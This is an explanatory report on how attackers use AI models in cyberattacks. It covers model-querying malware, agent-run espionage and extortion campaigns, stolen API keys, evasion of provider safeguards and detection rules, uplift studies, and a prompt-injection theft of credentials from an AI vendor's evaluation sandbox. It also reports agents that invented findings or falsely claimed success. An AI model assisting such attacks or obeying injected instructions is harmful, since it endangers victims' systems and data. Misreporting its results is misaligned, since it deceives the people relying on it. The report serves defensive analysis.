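Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says there are probably many more such exploits that nobody has traced to AI (Axios, 2026, *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*). This is plausible because a careful attacker would delete the explanations. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). AI may account for much of the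 rise, but the count would also grow if defenders got better at noticing zero-days.

Some attackers have automated the search for flaws. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that used Claude to look for flaws in security products around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, but only in its own laboratory.

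An attacker who asks a provider's model for help also gives the provider evidence. An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, gave Google's Gemini a script that contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key. Google used both to disrupt the campaign.

### Malware that consults a model

Some newer malware queries a model while running and acts on the reply, whereas ordinary malware contains its instructions. A person still has to write the malware, get it onto the victim's device and give it a goal, but doesn't have to plan every step.

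PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET discovered, gives an attacker remote access to an Android phone. It sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. The malware then makes the gesture as if the phone's owner had. This helps when menus differ between phones and a fixed list of taps might fail.

ESET first reported that PROMPTSPY used the model to keep itself running. Google later found that the prompt kept this goal separate from the rest of its text, so the developers could probably give the model other tasks. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware and found no copies in its app store. But PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new key for the model, so blocking one key may not stop it.

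| Malware | What the model does | Use in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSPY | Interprets an Android screen and chooses gestures | Google disabled its operators' assets |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system details | A Russian state group used it against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's computer for more secrets, using AI tools already installed there | Google saw it in real operations |
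| HONESTCUE | Writes the code that fetches further malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental, and unable to compromise a device |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts for ransomware | Proof of concept |

In June 2025, Google found the Russian group APT28 using PROMPTSTEAL, the first malware it had seen query a model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL queried an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's service, probably with stolen API tokens.

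So far this role has added less than the others. A competent programmer could have written PROMPTSTEAL's commands in advance, although generating them at run time keeps them out of the file, where a scanner might recognise them. The design also has weaknesses. The malware loses part of its function if it can't reach the model, and PROMPTSTEAL runs whatever the model returns without checking it.

### Models that carry out the attack

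A model acting as an operator runs as an agent with tools for scanning networks, testing passwords and copying data. The table compares five campaigns. Three have GTG names, short for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for attackers who abuse AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes GTG-1002, and Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the other two. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found the campaign that ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and Google disclosed exploit_agent in November 2026.

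| Campaign | Reach | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese state espionage | About 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions | Chose targets and approved the main escalations |
| GTG-20006, Russian-linked espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted | Chose each target and refined the automated workflows |
| GTG-50014, ShinyHunters affiliates | About 200 customers of one provider, among other victims | Set general goals and demanded payment |
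| Operator running on DeepSeek | More than 460 targets, including those attacked by hand | Gave the agent its task, and carried out all the successful attacks |
| exploit_agent, Russian-speaking hackers | French media, entertainment and education websites | Built and launched the system |

In the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, several copies of its coding agent, Claude Code, worked at the same time on different targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People in the group decided when to move from scanning to attack, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. Otherwise Claude mostly worked on its own, using standard open-source security tools.

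Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace, number and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain how it turned them into a percentage. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the ranges were two to six hours and 5 to 20 minutes. People's share of the time was roughly 3% to 5%, well below the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people across the whole campaign. The estimate depends on what one counts, and a few minutes spent choosing the target may matter more than hours of scanning.

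Claude's errors also hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this in 2025 as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The report drew criticism because it published little that outsiders could check. CyberScoop quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that it described off-the-shelf techniques and contained no indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and files that an attacker used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish these indicators so that other defenders can look for the same attack.

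Beaumont is right about the evidence. The point about familiar techniques is weaker, because Anthropic's main claim was about who did the work, and Anthropic acknowledged in the report that the tools were ordinary. Anthropic's 2026 report does include indicators for several groups. Microsoft had also described one of GTG-20006's methods in July, which gives some outside support to Anthropic's account of that group. But the estimates of how much Claude did still depend on Anthropic's reading of its own records.

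GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from finding targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 concentrated on Ukraine's government and armed forces, and on makers of drones and drone parts. It stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority. Anthropic's count of more than 20 organisations includes some that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance, though CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20.

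When a security product recognised the group's malware, the group's agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. Evading a new detection rule used to take a programmer days or weeks. Anthropic warns that a capable group could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can write new rules.

The GTG-50014 attackers wanted money, and Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One attacker broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

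As in the Salesloft Drift breach, the attackers could reach many companies through a single provider. AI made that access easier to use, because each customer's systems are different and someone has to find the valuable data in them. Anthropic found that the attackers often didn't understand these systems themselves. They gave the agents a general goal and left them to work out the details.

In the DeepSeek case, the agent failed, but the attacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers by working by hand. The agent found known flaws, downloaded public exploits and tried them, but the systems it chose didn't have the settings that the exploits needed. It also accidentally exposed the attacker's files to the internet, which let Unit 42 read its logs. Unit 42 says the agent narrowly failed. That seems generous, since finding targets that an exploit works on is a large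 part of an attack.

Otto reports that Google believes exploit_agent had, by November 2026, carried out the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end with no human involved. The system watches for security fixes to widely used software, infers which flaw a fix repairs, then writes an exploit and runs it. Google based its description of the hackers on Russian-language comments in the code and did not name a group or a state.

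More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that in several of its most serious cases a person directed every step. Autonomy mainly reduces the effort each attempt takes, which makes it worthwhile to attack organisations once considered too small.

### How attackers get access to models

Many attackers use ordinary accounts and falsely describe their work as authorised security testing, study or a hacking competition. A provider can't easily check such a claim from the conversation, because real testers and students ask similar questions. Google has also seen groups linked to China use software that registers accounts in bulk and pools them.

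Other attackers steal API keys, the credentials that programs use to send requests to a provider's model. Companies often leave these keys in public code or mobile apps by mistake. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets. Attackers can also collect keys through a compromised dependency such as LiteLLM.

Someone who steals the key that the office assistant uses can sell access to the model, or run agents for weeks and leave the company with the bill. The key also hides the thief, because the provider's records show requests from a legitimate customer, mixed with the assistant's normal work, which points investigators towards the wrong party. The provider can revoke the key, but that also cuts off the assistant until the company installs a new one.

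Attackers have used all three advantages. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, who used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

Some attackers also take over the computers. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud account, switched on AI services and requested more graphics processors. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who, working from a victim's cloud account, planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports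 on an AI agent built to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

Resellers connect the thieves with buyers. They offer cheap access and replace each stolen key when it stops working. Some also cheat their customers. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised discounted access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their credentials. Sellers also exaggerate what they have built. Google found that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a custom AI for hacking, ran on several commercial products, including Gemini.

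Attackers can run an open-weight model on their own computers or a victim's, where no provider can ban them or see their prompts. They can also remove the restrictions its developer trained into it. ITPro reports that a Chinese-linked group attacking US medical facilities ran a local model on compromised cloud systems. Open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, so attackers who use them give up some capability in return for privacy.

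### What providers can do

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also use classifiers, which are separate programs that look for signs of misuse in requests or replies. These classifiers can block a conversation or pass it to an investigator. If the investigator confirms an attack, the provider can ban the accounts, warn the victims and share what it has learned with the authorities and other companies.

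These measures do stop some attacks. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and disabled an account it believes belonged to the attacker who used DeepSeek. Google says Gemini refused when a Chinese group, UNC795, tried to create tools that broke its rules.

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) examines records of what attackers typed into Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which Cisco's security group, Talos, collected from the attackers' own machines. Talos found that safeguards gave little protection and that most attackers got the help they wanted without any sophisticated method. The records come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, so they don't establish how often safeguards fail against attackers in general, but they do show that the problem isn't limited to one company or to highly skilled attackers.

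Misuse is hard to prevent partly because security work is dual-use. Scanning a network or testing a password is legitimate if the owner has agreed to it, which the model usually can't verify. In GTG-1002, the individual tasks looked routine, and only the sustained pattern revealed an attack. A stricter classifier would catch more attackers but also block more defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it analyse its own breach.

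Bans also tend to come late. Anthropic took ten days to map the full extent of GTG-1002, banning accounts as it found them. By then the attackers had broken into some of their targets. A ban also does little to stop an attacker who can easily get another account or stolen key.

Refusals may also push an attacker to another model. Talos watched one person abandon a restricted model for an uncensored one, which completed the task. Unit 42 thinks OpenAI's and Anthropic's controls probably led the attacker it describes to choose DeepSeek. Refusals still help if the alternative model is less capable. The DeepSeek agent's failure doesn't show that DeepSeek was less capable, because a stronger model might also have failed against the same targets.

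Providers use verified access to try to solve the dual-use problem by checking who the customer is. A provider can confirm that a security team works for a real company and then give it fewer restrictions than a stranger would get. This makes trusted customers more attractive to attackers, since stealing one of their accounts would bring the same privileges. Anthropic has seen criminals target AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes for this reason. One such group, GTG-50020, tried and failed to gain access to an unreleased Claude model.

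### Restricted release and defensive use

A provider can also withhold a model from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a model of similar strength.

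Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not clearly tell whether Mythos is better at finding them in practice. These findings support the decision to restrict Mythos more clearly than they support the promised benefit to defenders, who mainly need to find flaws.

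Restricting a model can only delay attackers' access to its capabilities. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's September report found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, which is encouraging. But Fable was available for less than three months of the period covered, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected. The attackers in the report did considerable damage with the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which anyone could use.

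The abilities that make these models dangerous also help defenders. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for unknown flaws, helped find one that attackers were about to use, and Google stopped them. Another Google agent, CodeMender, writes fixes for such flaws but is still experimental. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from its GTG-1002 investigation.

Defenders have some advantages. A software company has its own source code and can test a program before release, and verified customers can get stronger models than an attacker with an ordinary account. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and exploit_agent uses the patch to work out how to attack everyone else. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and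 were probably AI-generated, but a single working exploit would be enough for an attack.

AI is therefore likely to help organisations that install updates quickly and harm those that don't. If a company takes a month to apply a fix, finding flaws sooner could make it less safe, because attackers can use each published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw before the company installs it.

### What each investigator can see

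A provider normally sees only the misuse of its own models. Anthropic says this about GTG-1002, so the group may also have used other companies' models. The provider also can't always see what happened in the victim's network after the model had finished its part. A victim or security company can study the damage and the attacker's code, but it often has to guess whether a model wrote that code, and which one. Google identified the AI-assisted zero-day from the exploit rather than from Gemini's records.

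The most complete evidence has come from attackers' own machines. Talos could read what people asked of several companies' models, and Unit 42 could compare an agent's work with its owner's. Both relied on attackers' mistakes, so their cases may overrepresent careless attackers.

Anthropic says the misuse cases it publishes are the most notable ones, not typical ones. The number of published cases depends on which companies investigate and what they publish, so it doesn't measure what share of attacks involve AI. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers are the least likely to be counted, because no provider has a record of their requests.

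## The spread of offensive capability to people with little skill

Most of the spies and criminals behind the best-documented AI campaigns already knew how to attack computers, and AI let them work faster and reach more victims. Offensive capability spreads when a model gives people the skill to carry out attacks they couldn't have managed alone. This is harder to establish than the use of AI in an attack, because it depends on what those people could have done without the model.

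### What uplift compares

Anthropic treats uplift as extra harm and looks for it in an attack's speed, scale and depth. In symbols, one person's uplift is

*U* = *Y*₁ − *Y*₀

where *Y*₁ is the result with AI and *Y*₀ the result the same person would have got without it. Having no AI doesn't mean having no help. The person could still use search engines, published exploits and the ready-made kits that criminals have sold to one another for years.

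A case report contains only *Y*₁, the outcome with AI. An investigator can read what the attacker asked a model and see what happened to the victim, but has to guess what would have happened without the model. More cases don't solve this problem, because they all lack the outcome without AI. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI, so the two groups should start with similar skills, and the difference between their average results estimates the average uplift.

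It also matters whose abilities AI improves. If AI lets an expert attack ten companies in the time it used to take to attack one, but doesn't help beginners, it will increase the number of attacks without adding to the number of people able to carry them out.

### Trials with novices

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of challenges. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

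On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were statistically insignificant, but the trial was too small to rule out a large effect. Even if all 157 participants had been novices, the margin of error on the difference between the half with AI and the half without could have been about 16 points either way, and a smaller group of novices makes it wider. The 18-point gain is therefore weak evidence of uplift.

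AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. With AI, novices finished challenges 2.2 times faster and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant and exclude everyone who gave up. Safeguards led the AI to refuse requests from half of the people using it, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times.

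A contest run by the security training company Hack The Box produced the opposite pattern. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 120 of the 1,078 teams used AI agents. These teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the human-only teams. Among elite teams the advantage reached 4.1 times, while less-skilled teams did worse. But teams weren't assigned AI at random, so those that used it may have differed in other ways. Contest teams also differ from complete beginners, who may have more to gain from basic help.

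Newer agents have made much of this evidence outdated. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges from the RAND trial to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process hung. In the original trial, participants had eight hours and mostly failed the harder challenges even with a chatbot's advice.

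The likely reason for the difference is that a chatbot's user still has to understand the advice, carry it out and work out what went wrong, while an agent does all of this itself. But the second RAND study didn't measure uplift directly, because the researchers ran the agent rather than giving it to novices. A beginner would have to install the agent, find a target and notice when the agent falsely reported success. The challenges also used vulnerable systems that nobody was defending. Within those limits, the result is good evidence that a person no longer needs much skill to exploit a weak system.

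Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use the progress that a different model had left on a target. If a company only partly cleans up after a break-in, the next attacker may need even less skill.

Other researchers test the models without human participants. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, presents a benchmark of eight attack tasks within a novice's reach. It studies how code from mid-2025 models helps "script kiddies", low-skilled opportunists who traditionally rely on other people's programs. Such a benchmark can measure the help models offer, but not whether a beginner could use it.

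### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines real attackers rather than volunteers given a set task in a trial. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour, so the sample is neither complete nor random. It omits attackers who used other companies' models, escaped detection or left few traces.

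The accounts produced 13,873 observed actions, covering all 14 ATT&CK tactics. Most people used AI to prepare for attacks. Malware development was the most common activity, in 560 accounts (67%), while only 54 (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement, or moving from one compromised machine to others in the victim's network. This difference matters for the spread of capability because beginners could always buy malware, but moving through a live network requires decisions based on what the attacker finds there.

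Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical sophistication, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model that can do more of the harmful work, and an interface that can automate it, such as an API or a coding agent |
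| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, but Guru and colleagues add them so that a case still registers when one factor is zero. For example, an inexperienced user might produce a working exploit by experimenting with a coding agent, with no intention of attacking anyone. Multiplication would score that case zero because there is no intent, while addition still counts the model's contribution and the potential damage.

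The score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves. It doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't strictly measure uplift, because an expert with an obvious criminal purpose would receive many of the threat points even if the model had added nothing.

The share of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers' activities are becoming riskier "without requiring the actors themselves to become any more skilled."

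A change in which accounts entered the sample could produce the same rise, and Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. The odds that a sampled account was medium risk or higher rose from 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of about 2.5. If riskier accounts became 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones, that alone would explain the rise. A factor of 1.6 would explain about half of it.

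Detection appears to have changed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, near the middle of the study period, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. In response, Anthropic began building a classifier for such activity. Agents may also leave longer records than chatbots, which would make their users' accounts more likely to contain enough detail for the study.

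The shift in the mix of activities is some evidence of a real change. Between the two half-years, the search for accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. But these figures come from the same sample, so they don't remove the problem. Some of the increase in risk is probably real, because models improved a great deal during the year, but the 22.6-point rise is not a reliable measure of its size. It also doesn't measure the number of attackers, since it is a share of the accounts that Anthropic chose to study.

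### Does skill still matter?

If AI replaces skill, unskilled attackers should be nearly as dangerous as skilled ones. Guru and colleagues tested this by removing technical sophistication from the score and correlating it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

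This fits the idea that AI has narrowed the gap, but the measure of skill is poor. Claude graded each person's sophistication from their prompts and use of tools, so the grade partly reflects work done with AI's help. An expert who types a short, careless request may look like a beginner. Such errors normally weaken a correlation. There is also no comparable sample from before these models existed, so nobody can tell whether the gap (16 techniques versus 20) used to be wider.

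The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. GTG-1002, the Chinese state group that had Claude Code carry out most of its attacks, used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques, yet GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100. It stood out because its system let the model link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next.

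Every action in the study matched a technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, but the catalogue doesn't record whether a person or a model chose the action, or whether anyone approved it. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for autonomous decisions and for AI that coordinates a whole attack, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. The categories would be most useful to a provider, since a victim often can't tell whether a person or a model made a decision.

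AI agents also make it harder to judge an attacker's skill. Investigators used to treat a broad range of techniques as a sign of an experienced team, but an agent can now supply that range. Anthropic reports that several groups used free, public frameworks that provide much of the system around the agent, so a beginner doesn't have to build what GTG-1002 built.

### What skill the attackers had

A ransomware seller in the UK is the clearest case of someone who lacked the skill for the work. By January 2025, the seller, whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004, was advertising ransomware and related tools on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently couldn't implement the encryption or fix faults without Claude. Anthropic inferred this from the account's activity, but requests for help are reasonable evidence of what someone can't do.

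The seller may have gained much more capability than the buyers did. People without programming skills could already buy ransomware from competent developers, so one more seller only slightly widened their choice. Anthropic reports the prices but no sales or victims. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Advanced features in malware therefore no longer reliably indicate whether its author is a skilled programmer or a beginner.

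Amazon reported another case in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal, whose technical ability Amazon judged to be limited, had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker got in through weak passwords on devices whose management pages were open to the internet, and moved on when a network was better defended. AI greatly increased the number of victims the attacker could reach, but didn't enable them to defeat good security.

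It is harder to judge the skill of GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist who attacked political and media organisations using stolen keys. Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI turns "low-level" activists into serious threats. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and used it against at least four victims. The activist also copied about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform and built a search engine that let people look up individuals affiliated with the targeted movement.

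This is a lot of work for one person, and AI must have saved much of the labour. But Anthropic doesn't document what the activist could do beforehand. The campaign included a custom scanner, a system for managing several agents and a way to blend in with legitimate traffic. Either the activist knew enough to ask for these, or the model suggested them. This would be a clear case of a novice gaining an expert's abilities only if the model suggested them.

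GTG-10007 is a good example of AI multiplying the work of a small team with relevant training. Its members were not novices, even though two were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering in China's Hunan province. One had been an intern at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another company. The group targeted about 50 organisations and broke into an education company and a retailer.

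The cases in Anthropic's September report support the claim that a small number of people can now carry out sophisticated attacks, which is narrower than the report's own claim that such attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers." The ransomware seller and the FortiGate criminal are better evidence for the broader claim, but the seller has no known victims and the criminal succeeded only against weak defences.

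### What models can do, and for how much

The models in those cases are already out of date. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

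Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, objected that the model started inside the network and faced no monitoring or defensive tools. That criticism was fair, as was the point that Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 had come close in its best run. Epoch AI still judged in its review that the jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was real.

AISI's next major test, a network called *Zero Energy*, addressed part of Bowley's objection. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls and no deliberately built way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months creating it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and also gives the times and costs.

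| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations. All 12 runs succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78% at the 95% confidence level. Even that rate would be remarkable on a network that experts had tried to secure.

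Some of the conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that public users face, so a criminal with an ordinary account wouldn't get the same performance. The costs cover only the use of the model, not the work of choosing a victim and making money from the break-in.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found limits to what GPT-6 Astra could do against real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. For novices, the improvement matters more than the remaining limit, because most of them would be looking for an easy target.

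Open-weight models could give novices similar abilities without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on short security tasks, but on simulated networks it matched only the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved the RAND challenges, so an open model can probably solve at least some of them.

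If the gap stays the same, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. But when they do catch up, their developers won't be able to withdraw them, and AISI met few refusals in its tests. Price won't be much of an obstacle either, since a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

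### Whether capability turns into crime

Sceptics can accept these results and still doubt that AI will produce many new criminals. An attacker has to find a worthwhile victim, break in, keep going after failures and profit from the attack. A model that can move through a network helps with only part of this. Anthropic finds that people still choose the targets, review the stolen data and handle the money, even in highly automated campaigns. Someone who has never extorted a company may not know how to negotiate a ransom or hide the payment.

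The need for patience is the weakest of these obstacles. Many beginners give up when a tool fails, but an agent will try another approach, and the RAND trial suggests that even a chatbot encourages novices to continue. Aguirre and colleagues advise security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers. The need for access is a somewhat stronger obstacle, since getting in often depends on a stolen password or an unpatched device, but the FortiGate case suggests that agents can search for both on a large scale.

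Making money is harder to automate. An attack is profitable on average if

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of both getting in and getting paid, *V* is the payment and *c* is the cost of trying. At $168 per attempt and a 1% chance of success, an attacker breaks even with a payment of $16,800. At $5,000 per attempt, the payment would have to be $500,000. Cheaper attempts therefore make small organisations worth attacking, but they don't help someone who has no way to collect, because *p* is then close to zero.

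Attackers with little skill can get around that obstacle. A novice who breaks in can sell the access or the data to a more experienced criminal for a smaller but easier profit. Activists don't need to get paid. GTG-50029 published the stolen information, and someone who wants only to damage a former employer could stop after deleting the files. Low-skilled attackers of this kind may be the first to benefit fully from AI.

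Sceptics also argue that defenders get uplift too. In a two-week exercise, AISI used leading models to look for weaknesses in a test version of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out such gains. Guru and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run.

That may well be true of organisations like AISI, which had engineering and security teams to run the exercise and fix what it found. A small company with no security staff is a more likely victim for a novice, and may not run such a search. For these companies, the balance between attack and defence depends on whether AI helps an ordinary office worker secure a network as much as it helps a beginner attack one. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, which would help answer this, particularly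 if the defenders were as inexperienced as the attackers.

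## Classifying an incident that crosses several classes

The five classes are easy to tell apart when an attack has only one step, but many attacks have more. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, hijacked one company's AI system and used the keys it stole there to attack others. Classifying this incident only as hijacking leaves out the later attacks, and classifying it only as use as an attack tool leaves out how the group got the keys.

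### What GTG-50020 did

Anthropic reports that the group broke into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

The group then turned to the AI industry. One target was an AI vendor with an automated evaluation sandbox. The group injected malicious instructions into the sandbox and obtained the credentials it held, including the vendor's production keys for several providers' models. It used these keys to continue attacking the vendor and to attack unrelated targets at the same time. According to Anthropic, the group switched automatically from its own keys to the victim's, so it must have been using AI in its attacks before it stole anything.

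In a follow-on campaign, the group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating one path that had worked with small changes. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen ways to get it without success. The group used the same infrastructure as in the earlier attacks, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it used the stolen keys to run this campaign, or how many of the thirty companies lost anything.

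### The six stages of an attack

Truong-Le and colleagues divide an attack on an agent into six stages:

1. Insertion: the attacker puts hostile content into something the agent may use, such as a web page, a tool description or a stored memory.
2. Exposure and selection: the agent comes across the content, for example while browsing or choosing a tool.
3. Interpretation and planning: the agent treats the content as an instruction, as evidence or as coming from someone with authority.
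4. Activation and action: the content leads to a side effect, such as a command or a data leak.
5. Persistence and propagation: the attacker's influence lasts in memory or an installed component, or spreads to other agents.
6. Detection, containment and recovery: defenders find the attack, limit the damage and repair what they can.

GTG-50020's attack on the sandbox went through the first four stages. The fifth fits less well, because the hostile instructions didn't need to remain in the vendor's system. The attacker kept a copy of the keys, which would work until someone revoked them. Deleting the instructions would have cleaned the sandbox without stopping the attacks on other companies.

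### Choosing one primary class

A person classifying an incident first has to decide how many attacks it contains. Truong-Le and colleagues split an incident into separate attacks only where the method of attack differs, so having several stages or kinds of damage doesn't alone make it more than one attack.

The coder assigns each attack one primary class based on its decisive cause and records everything else, such as the target and the impact, separately. Memory poisoning is the primary class only if the attack could not work without the poisoned memory. If the memory delivered an instruction that could have arrived another way, the primary class is prompt injection.

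Applying the rule still requires judgement. In one case, a hidden backdoor took effect when an agent used a tool. One coder classed the incident as a tool attack because the harm appeared during tool use, while the other classed it as a backdoor. The person resolving the disagreement classed it as a backdoor because nobody had tampered with the tool.

Under the rule, GTG-50020's attack on the sandbox counts once, with prompt injection as its primary class and the stolen keys as its impact. The thirty later targets would add little to the count, because the group was repeating one method. Attacks the group ran with the stolen keys would count only if they targeted another agent.

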